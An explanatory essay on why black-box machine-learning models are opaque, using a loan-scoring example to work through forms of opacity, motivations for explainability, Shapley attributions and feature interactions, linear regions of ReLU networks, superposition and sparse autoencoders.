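# Why black-box machine-learning models are opaque, and why that creates demands for transparency, interaction and trust

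## What a black-box model is and why people ask for explanations

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, whether or not they can see inside it. Deep neural networks and large groups of decision trees are the usual examples. These models often predict well, but even someone who can see every number in one usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. People who ask for explanations tend to give three reasons: decisions should be transparent, people should be able to work with the model, and they need some way to judge whether to trust its inferences.

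### From a linear score to a deep network

A machine-learning model is a trained function that turns inputs into a prediction. A bank, for example, might use one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The inputs, or features, might be monthly income, the share of income that already goes on debt, the number of late payments in the past year and the years spent in the current job. The bank has records of thousands of earlier loans and knows which customers repaid. In training, a computer uses these records to set the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights, so that its predictions are close to what happened. The bank keeps some records out of training, and the model's test-set accuracy is the share of these that it predicts correctly.

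A linear score multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights and b is a starting value. Suppose that every applicant starts with 50 points, gains 5 for each 1,000 of monthly income and 2 for each year in the job, and loses half a point for each per cent of income spent on debt and 10 points for each late payment. An applicant with a monthly income of 3,000, 40 per cent of it spent on debt, two late payments and four years in the job scores 50 + 15 − 20 − 20 + 8 = 33. If the bank requires at least 40 points, it refuses the loan. It is easy to see that with one fewer late payment the applicant would have scored 43 and got the loan. Real credit scoring is sometimes similar. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the US scoring company FICO trains its credit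 models with logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Does more than 35 per cent of income go on debt? If so, were there two or more late payments? If so, the result is a refusal. Training picks the questions and the cut-off points. For the applicant above, both answers are yes, and they fully explain the refusal.

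An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models by voting or adding. A random forest, a common kind, might contain 500 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the old loans. If 310 trees output "refuse" and 190 output "approve", the bank refuses the loan. Any one tree may still be readable, but the refusal now rests on 310 separate chains of questions.

A deep network consists of small units in layers. Each unit computes its own linear score and then applies a simple non-linear step, such as turning negative values into zero. The results are the inputs to the next layer. Because these steps are non-linear, changing an input does not always have the same effect. A third late payment might make no difference to one applicant but lead to another being refused the loan, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of the others. Even a small network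 for the loan problem, with four features and two layers of 100 units, has 10,701 adjustable numbers, compared with five in the linear score.

### Open to inspection and still opaque

Suppose the bank prints all 10,701 numbers and gives them to the refused applicant. Nothing is secret any more, and with enough patience the applicant can repeat the arithmetic and get the same refusal. But no line of the printout corresponds to a rule such as "ten points off for each late payment", and repeating the calculation doesn't explain the refusal.

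In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) traces the opacity of black-box models to how developers build them. Developers choose the type of model, the learning procedure and the data, but they do not normally choose the weights. Inspecting the weights afterwards helps little, because they interact non-linearly and what a network has learned need not correspond to individual weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) likewise holds that opening up a black box resolves only some aspects of opacity.

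Opacity is the lack of understanding of how a model reaches its outputs, and some of its causes have nothing to do with non-linearity. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. All three can affect an applicant who is refused a loan. If the bank keeps its model as a trade secret, a disclosure rule would solve the problem. If the bank publishes the code but the applicant cannot read it, an expert could help. If the expert has both the code and the weights and still cannot say what led to the refusal, neither remedy works. Only this third form is specific to black-box models, since a bank can also keep a five-number linear score secret.

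How opaque a system is also depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be, roughly, the things one could cite to explain what the system did, and applies the idea to a loan-risk system. A bank teller needs to know what format to use when typing a date of birth. A back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors led to the refusal. An examiner wants to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk, and if it does, a developer has to find the internal variables to change.

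Most of these people could get what they need without seeing the model's weights. The examiner, for example, asks about a correlation between birthplace and risk, and Zednik describes answering that question as "looking out" at the environment instead of looking inside the system. The same model can therefore be transparent enough for the teller but opaque to the developer, so a call to open the black box is incomplete unless it specifies who needs an explanation and which question it should answer.

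Transparency, the opposite of opacity, also comes at several levels. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as the ten points for a late payment do. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. For deep networks, Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

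These distinctions undermine the usual view that linear models and trees are readable and networks are not. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that any of them, if large enough, could be less transparent than a compact network. A network with the four loan features and a single layer of three units has 19 adjustable numbers. A person with a pencil can work through it in a few minutes, but not through a linear score with 50,000 weights.

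Even a short linear score can be easy to misread. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy. To match a deep network, a linear model also often needs features so heavily engineered that their weights no longer mean much to anyone. Lipton grants linear models an undisputed advantage only in algorithmic transparency, which is probably the level of transparency that matters least to a refused applicant.

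### Where the three motivations come from

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The phrase covers all three motivations. Understanding corresponds to transparency, and managing to the ability to work with a system. The word "appropriately" implies that people can trust a model too much as well as too little.

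DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. The agency had particular users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who must know why an algorithm recommended investigating some activity, or a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system in future missions.

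DARPA presented the problem of explaining AI systems as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems drew logical inferences from symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of the steps could serve as the explanation. But these systems were expensive to build and brittle. The methods that displaced them, including random forests and deep networks, build their own internal representations from data.

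Samek and Müller (2019) say more exactly, in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that people regard deep models as black boxes because of "their nested non-linear structure". Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) had already used the phrase in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Each layer applies a non-linear function to the previous layer's output, so a network of three layers computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and a change in the applicant's income affects the output only through all three functions. The phrase fits networks better than ensembles, because the trees in an ensemble are not nested in one another. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) also counted random forests and boosting, another way of combining many small models, among the non-linear models that act like a black box.

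Samek and Müller want people to be able to verify a model's reasoning where a single wrong decision can endanger lives or lose a great deal of money. They do not call for explanations where mistakes do little harm, such as when a phone camera fails to recognise a face. They also give scientific insight and compliance with the law as reasons for explanation. They observe that an explanation can make a patient feel better by giving the patient a part in the decision, even when the patient lacks the medical knowledge to check it. That may well be true, but this benefit is different from verification, because an explanation could comfort the patient just as much when the model is wrong.

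Lipton reviewed the literature and found five things people hope to get from interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Causality is the hope that associations in a model will suggest causes for scientists to test, as a regression might reveal the association between thalidomide and birth defects. Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. A credit score might not, because borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, and the score may then lose its power to predict repayment. Informativeness means giving a human decision-maker more than the bare output. Lipton compares the bare output to the answer of an adviser who names only one conference when a doctoral student asks where to send a paper.

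Lipton is sceptical of trust as a reason for wanting explanations. If trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and an explanation adds nothing.

In all these cases, Lipton finds a mismatch between how a model performs on the test set and the consequences people face once it is in use. The standard measures use only predictions and correct answers, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something those measures leave out. The bank's model may be right about 95 per cent of the held-back loans and still treat applicants unlawfully or fail in a recession. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives a simpler example, in which basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset. A classifier can then label everything orange a basketball and still do very well on held-out images.

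Some of the demand for explanations would therefore disappear if people could measure the missing objective directly or write it into the training, and Lipton recommends richer performance measures. But ethics and legality are hard to write down as a function, so the demand for explanations is likely to stay where those are the concern.

### What the literature says it wants

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) covers about 400 contributions to the field and lists works by goal. One work can appear under several goals.

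| Goal | What people want from an explainable model | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information about the problem and the model's inner relations | 111 |
| Transferability | Knowing a model's limits and reusing what it has learned | 50 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to take part in development | 31 |
| Confidence | Assurance that the model is stable and reliable | 15 |
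| Fairness | A check for bias and unethical use | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | 9 |
| Interactivity | Users' ability to adjust and interact with the model | 8 |
| Causality | Clues to cause and effect | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowing what private data the model has captured | 1 |

Trust and interaction, two of the three standard motivations, come near the bottom of the table. Transparency has no row because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a property of models, but most of the works listed under informativeness try to extract a model's inner relations, which is much the same goal. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also complain that DARPA's phrase omits purposes such as causality, transferability and fairness, and their count seems to justify the complaint about transferability.

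A different way of sorting gives a different order. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, found more than 100 publications that call explainability indispensable to what users, regulators and others want. They list 78 works under trust and 29 under transparency. Both tallies record what researchers say their work is for, so neither is a safe guide to how much people need each thing. Of the 78 works under trust, 67 did not empirically test the claim that explainability is indispensable. Among the other 11, two found supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

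Much of this research concerns post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. One kind, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its share in one prediction. The linear score needs no separate method, because its sum already shows the 20 points lost to late payments. For deep networks, Samek and colleagues describe a technique that distributes the output value backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs, whose portions add up to the output.

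These methods appeal to people in large part because they don't change the model or its accuracy. Lipton warns that developers who tune them to satisfy the people asking for explanations may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton's example is college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

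## How non-linear structure takes away the fixed effect of an input

In the linear score for the loan, a late payment lowers the score by ten points whether the applicant earns 2,000 a month or 20,000, so the coefficient fully describes the input's effect. A deep network has no single number that does this. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, attribute this to nested non-linear processing, as Samek and Müller do, and note that it hides which information in the input a decision needed. The difficulty appears even in a network with two inputs.

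### A network with two hidden units

This network has two hidden units between its inputs and its output. Each computes a difference and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x₁ is the monthly income an applicant states, in thousands, and x₂ is the income on the applicant's payslips. At most one of the units is above zero, and the output is the size of the gap between the two incomes. A bank might use this gap as a warning sign.

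| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with x₁ raised by 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The applicant at (3, 1) already overstates, so stating another 1,000 widens the gap. For the applicant at (1, 3), the same increase narrows the gap by the same amount. At (1, 1), a small change to x₁ in either direction increases the output. No single coefficient for x₁ fits all these cases, and an average would mislead because, in a group with equal numbers of applicants at (3, 1) and (1, 3), the average effect of raising x₁ is zero even though raising it changes the output for every applicant.

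Here the effect of the stated income depends on the payslips. Researchers call it a feature interaction when one input's effect depends on the values of other inputs. Interactions are common in language. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) uses a film review with the words "not heartwarming or entertaining", in which "not" matters mostly because it changes the effect of the words after it.

Interactions between features, more than curvature, are mainly what make the effect of an input hard to state. A model can be non-linear without any interactions. Suppose the bank gives 5 points for each 1,000 of income up to 4,000 and no points for income above that. The effect of a pay rise then depends on the applicant's present income but on no other feature. The bank can no longer use a single coefficient for income, but it can print a graph for each feature. An interaction between two features needs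 a surface, and one among three or more is hard to draw at all. The loan model's four features form only six pairs, but the pixels in a small image of 784 pixels form 306,936, and larger groups can interact too.

### Giving each input a single number

Feature attribution might seem to offer a replacement for the lost coefficient, since it too gives each input a number. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Applied to a model, it starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature's value is the change in output when that feature switches, averaged over all possible orders. For n features the formula is:

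φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can be switched in only two orders. For the income network at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, switching x₁ first changes the output by +1, from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 0). Switching x₁ second changes it by −1, from 1 at (0, 1) to 0 at (1, 1). The average is 0, and by symmetry x₂ also gets 0. But changing either income alone changes the output, so an applicant would be wrong to conclude from the two zeros that neither income mattered.

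The Shapley values of 0 are correct. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* states that Shapley values must add up to the difference between the output with all features present and the output with none. Both outputs are 0 here, so the values must sum to 0. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Shapley value as evenly splitting any effect that a group of features creates only in combination, which also gives each income figure a value of 0. Each figure adds 1 on its own, but together they give 0 instead of 2, so their joint effect is −2. Each figure's half of that effect is −1, which cancels the 1 it adds on its own.

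The same problem occurs away from (1, 1), which lies exactly where one unit takes over from the other. At (3, 1), with the same baseline, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 0, yet raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1.

The same thing happens with other functions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. All three features get the same Shapley value, although a change in x₂ or x₃ has twice the impact of a change in x₁. The paper proposes grouping x₂ and x₃ and giving the group one joint value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a more general case. When a model multiplies independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. If three such features have the values 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature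 gets a third of it.

How much of an output is due to x₁ is a different question from what happens if x₁ changes. In a linear score the two questions have nearly the same answer, because a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, and anyone who knows the distance can recover the coefficient. Once features interact, the effect of changing a feature can no longer be recovered from its Shapley value in this way. A method that divides the output among features can therefore be fair by its own rules and still be useless to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

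The division of credit also depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) and integrated gradients, a related method that adds up the effects of small changes along a straight path from the baseline to the input. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. From (1, 0), x₂ gets all of it, because only x₂ changes along the path, and both answers are valid. In the income network, the same change of baseline shifts the Shapley values from 0 and 0 to 0 and −1.

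How we define an absent feature also matters. If every applicant's stated income matched the payslips, no applicant would have the inputs (1, 0) or (0, 1), yet the calculation above relies on the network's output at both points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that avoiding such unrealistic inputs changes what the numbers mean, even though the model stays the same.

An obvious response is to report the interactions as well. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) scores them for individual predictions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a family of scores that includes interactions among groups of features, up to a size the user chooses, on the grounds that single-feature values cannot express synergy or redundancy. For the income network at (1, 1), the complete list is 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −2 for the pair. This is a good explanation, and readers can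 see that the figures cancel.

With every group size included, though, the list can have one term for each non-empty set of features. That means 15 terms for four features and 1,048,575 for twenty, which is more than anyone could read, even if computing them took no effort. Scoring interactions also weakens the appeal of the Shapley value, which is that only one way of dividing the output satisfies a few reasonable-sounding rules. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), the natural extensions of those rules no longer give a unique answer when interactions get their own scores. One older set of interaction scores is unique because of an extra rule, but its scores do not add up to the total they are meant to divide.

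### Linear regions

The income network has coefficients, but they depend on which input is larger. Where x₁ is larger than x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂, with coefficients 1 and −1. Where x₂ is larger, the coefficients are −1 and 1. Each half of the plane is a linear region, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines as a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network computes a linear function.

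Every ReLU network divides its input space in this way. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero). As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes one linear formula, however many layers it has. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so it has at most 2^N linear regions.

With a single hidden layer the limit is much lower. Each unit switches along one flat boundary, a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. For n₀ inputs and n₁ units, a known result on cutting up space with flat boundaries puts the maximum at

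C(n₁, 0) + C(n₁, 1) + … + C(n₁, n₀)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. A loan model with four features and one layer of 200 units can therefore have up to 66,018,451 regions, each with its own five-number score.

### What depth does to the regions

Stacking layers can multiply regions instead of adding them. The standard example uses one input and the tent function:

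t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

The function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Computing it takes two hidden units and gives two linear pieces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this step can be repeated, because the output also lies between 0 and 1 and is a valid input for another copy of the same module. Since t(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1 in each half of the interval, in reverse in the second half, the second copy produces a complete tent in each half. The function t(t(x)) therefore has four linear pieces, and every further copy doubles the number.

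Ten copies use 20 hidden units and give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because the pieces meet at 1,023 kinks and each unit adds at most one. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) gives the general minimum as 2^L − 1 units for L copies. With ten copies, the effect of x is either +1,024 or −1,024 per unit of x, and it changes sign 1,023 times between x = 0 and x = 1.

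Montúfar and colleagues describe the mechanism as folding. A layer can send different parts of the input space to the same values, so whatever later layers compute applies to all of those parts, much as one cut through a folded sheet of paper makes several holes. The income network folds the plane along the line x₁ = x₂. This gives the applicants at (3, 1) and (1, 3) the same value, and any layer added after the output would treat them alike.

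With this idea they proved a lower bound on the largest number of regions that a deep ReLU network can have. Take n₀ inputs and L hidden layers with n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, each layer having at least as many units as there are inputs. The maximum is then at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

Each hidden layer except the last does the folding and contributes a factor equal to its number of units divided by the number of inputs, rounded down, and raised to the power of the number of inputs. The formula multiplies these factors together, then multiplies the result by the largest number of regions that the last hidden layer, which makes the cuts, could create on its own.

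For the loan network with four features and two layers of 100 units, the bound comes to 25⁴ × 4,087,976, or about 1.6 trillion regions, compared with 66 million for the same 200 units in one layer. If all layers have the same width, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the width. *The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) gives this as a rigorous mathematical explanation for using deep models.

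### What happens in networks that people train

The bound applies to the best possible choice of weights, and training may not come close to that choice. A network whose weights are all zero has only one region at any depth. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied where ordinary networks fall between these extremes.

They first showed that the tent construction is fragile. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a sawtooth network, most of the pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had anticipated this worry, and their position is compatible with the result. They observed that a small enough disturbance never destroys a region, so the chance of getting a network with very many regions is not zero, though they said it may be very small.

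Nakhleh and Nowak attribute the fragility to scale. If each tent reaches a height of only 1/2, its output never enters the half of the interval where the next tent slopes down, so stacking more copies never produces a second tooth. Producing more teeth requires stretching the signal again at every layer. This stretching accumulates in a measure of size based on the weights, and by that measure the ten-fold tent function has a size of more than a million. When the measure is held fixed, extra layers add almost nothing to what a ReLU network with one input can represent.

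Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a network with random weights, as at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons (hidden units) times the length of the segment. Depth has no separate effect. Along the line, a new region begins when a neuron's input crosses a threshold, switching the neuron on or off. With random weights of ordinary size, the input rarely swings back and forth across that threshold many times, so each neuron contributes a roughly constant number of boundaries.

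Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and reached between 95 and 98 per cent accuracy on test images. They counted the exact number of regions along lines that each passed through the origin and a randomly chosen training image, using 100 lines in each of six training runs. At the start of training, the count was very close to the number of neurons. It dipped early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value throughout.

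A companion experiment measured how far 10,000 random points lay from the nearest region boundary. During training, the average distance multiplied by the number of neurons stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5. For a network with 192 neurons, that is an average distance of roughly 0.002 to 0.008.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, tested whether a task harder than recognising digits would produce more regions by making networks memorise noise. They replaced some of the digit labels with random ones, and separately gave random labels to random points in a plane. Memorising noise should favour a function with many pieces, but the number of regions rose only slightly as the noise increased. When the task became too hard, the network failed to learn it instead of forming more regions. A small example in the textbook *Mathematical theory of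 deep learning* (2024) is consistent with these results. A random network with two inputs and two layers of ten units had 114 regions, and one with five layers of five units had 110.

These results weaken the case that deep networks are opaque because depth splits the input space into exponentially many regions, but the total can still be large. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that the average number over the whole input space is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by the factorial of the number of inputs. For the loan network this is 200⁴/24, or about 67 million. That is far below 1.6 trillion and almost the same as for a single layer of 200 units, but it still allows 67 million different linear scores for one loan product. The theory is even less restrictive for the digit networks, because when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound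 on the regions in each unit of volume rises to 2 to the power of the number of neurons, which is no lower than the number of possible on-off patterns. All the experiments used small, simple networks, so they are weak evidence about the largest models in use.

### How much of the opacity this explains

For any one applicant, the bank can work out the exact linear formula that the network applies by noting which units are on, ignoring the rest and multiplying the weights through. This takes a fraction of a second. The resulting formula has the same form as the readable score that the network replaced.

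If the nearest boundary is only a few thousandths away, a formula that is exact for this applicant may not be exact for one who earns slightly more, and it need not hold after a large pay rise. But the number of boundaries can exaggerate the problem, because crossing one normally switches a single unit and may barely change the coefficients. Neither the region counts nor the distances measure how much the coefficients change, which is what an applicant would care about.

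Counting regions is also a poor way to measure opacity. The ten-fold tent function has 1,024 pieces, but "apply the tent ten times" describes it completely. The income network has no fixed effect for either input, but it is easy to explain as the gap between stated and documented income. The linear score with 50,000 weights has only one region, yet it is unreadable. Within a single region of a digit network, the formula still has 784 coefficients, one for each pixel, and knowing that pixel 412 has a weight of 0.03 is not much help.

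Non-linearity therefore explains why an account that gives each input one number cannot be right everywhere, but not why people often fail to find a better account in other terms. They can find one for the income network because its hidden units have clear meanings. The unit h₁ is the amount by which the applicant overstates income, and h₂ is the amount by which they understate it. Hidden units in a large network seldom have such clear meanings.

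Non-linearity also makes it hard to be sure one has seen everything the model does. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some depend on the on-off patterns of the units and others only on the function that the network computes, so the counts can differ. With one hidden layer, a computer can quickly decide whether a network has more than one region. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logical puzzle.

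With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region becomes NP-complete under the four definitions based on the function. No known method solves every problem of this class efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network's output is zero everywhere. If some assignment does, the output rises above zero in a small area around the matching input. Deciding whether the network ever outputs anything but zero is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. For networks with two or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues also proved strong limits on how well any efficient method could approximate the number of regions.

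These are worst-case results, and the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick could count regions exactly because they looked only along lines and across planes. A full search may be possible for a model with four features, but generally not for one with 784. Still, an examiner of a bank's model might well worry about the situation in the proof, where a network follows one simple rule for almost everybody and departs from it for a few unusual combinations of features. Even with all the weights, the examiner may have no practical way to rule that out. There may also be no practical way to confirm that a replacement network is equivalent to the original. Stargalla and colleagues give an efficient test of whether two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function. For two or more hidden layers, they show that the problem is coNP-complete, so an efficient test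 that always works would also solve the logical puzzles.

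## Why the inner units of a deep network are hard to name

The hidden units of the income network have clear meanings because a person chose its weights to compute two differences. When a bank trains a network on old loans, the training procedure sets the weights, and it does not require a unit to represent something people have a word for.

### Written and learned structure

A programmer who writes the loan rules as an ordinary program might create a variable called "late_payments" and add a line that refuses the loan if the variable exceeds one. The program would run just as well if the variable were called "x7". The name is there for other people, and it fits because the programmer was thinking about late payments when writing the line.

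Training usually starts from random weights. The computer measures how far the network's predictions are from what happened to the old loans, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight w, and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this update many thousands of times. No term in the formula measures whether a unit makes sense to anyone. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, as Zednik does, that developers do not design what the network learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs from its internal parts.

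A network's error is often the same whether or not its hidden units stand for things we can name. Suppose two hidden units, without ReLU, hold an applicant's monthly income in thousands (a) and the percentage of income spent on debt (b), and the next layer computes 5a − 0.5b. A second network could hold p = a + b, a sum nobody has a word for, and q = a − b, and compute 2.25p + 2.75q. For an applicant who earns 3,000 a month and spends 40 per cent of it on debt, the first network gives 15 − 20 = −5 and the second gives 96.75 − 101.75 = −5. The two networks agree on every other applicant too, so the error gives no reason to prefer the one whose units have names.

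ReLU removes much of this freedom. It acts on each unit separately, so mixing two units before applying it generally changes what the network computes. There is therefore more reason to look for meaning in the individual units of a ReLU network, though researchers still disagree about how strong that reason is.

A unit may also track something real that the person inspecting it doesn't recognise. A commenter on the blog post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics inspecting part of a network that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The researcher could look through several examples without seeing what they have in common.

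### Three concepts in two units

The units p and q each mix two quantities even though the layer has enough units to give each quantity its own. A network can also store more learned concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition, and some concepts then have to share units.

Suppose a loan network has learned to recognise three things about applicants: seasonal work (A), a recent house move (B) and a joint application (C). Few applicants have more than one of them. The network has only two units in which to store all three, and unlike ReLU units these can hold negative values. It gives each concept a direction, which is a pair of values for the two units:

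A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, these are three arrows from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, their directions add up. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, gives the general form as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept.

The next layer reads a concept back by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number in that concept's direction, adding the results and applying ReLU. For an applicant who has recently moved, the units hold (−0.5, 0.87). The reading for B is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), which is 1 apart from rounding. The readings for A and C are both about −0.5, and ReLU turns them into zero.

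| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one concept is present, the network recovers it exactly. If two are present, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out, and the applicant looks the same as one with none of them. The arrangement therefore works well only because the concepts rarely occur together.

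The units are confusing when studied one at a time. Unit 1 has the value 1 for seasonal workers and −0.5 for people who have moved and for joint applicants. Unit 2 is positive for people who have moved and negative for joint applicants. Researchers call units like these, which respond to several distinct concepts, polysemantic. A better name for unit 1 would not help, because each concept corresponds to a direction across both units.

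A layer of n units has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand units could therefore hold far more than a few thousand concepts with little interference, as long as few of them are present at a time.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer units and then reconstruct it. When the features were often active together, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, the networks kept more features than they had units. For example, a network with two units represented five equally important features as directions that formed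 a pentagon. The researchers knew what the features were because they had made them up, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

### Recovering the concepts with a sparse autoencoder

A researcher who studies a real network sees only the values of its units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to recover the directions that represent concepts from those values.

The researcher first runs the original network on a large amount of text and records the values in one layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the layer has 1,000 units, each token gives a list x of 1,000 numbers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns this into a much longer list:

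f = ReLU(Wx + b)

The entries of f are called latents. If there are 64 times as many latents as units, the list has 64,000 entries.

The training then forces most latents to be zero for any one token. Some autoencoders do this with a penalty on active latents, and others keep only a fixed number of the largest ones, such as 32, and set the rest to zero. The second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, gives each latent its own direction d and tries to rebuild the original values by adding up the active ones:

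x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a fixed starting point. With the penalty version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second grows as more latents become active, and the researcher chooses λ to set its weight. Attempts to name the latents begin only after training, when a person or a language model reads the passages in which a latent is most active and describes what they have in common.

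This can find concepts that nobody has specified because the requirement for few active latents favours the right directions. In the loan example, most applicants with any of the three concepts lie on one of three arrows. Three latents that point along the arrows can rebuild each of these applicants with a single active latent, whereas three latents pointing elsewhere would need two for at least some of them.

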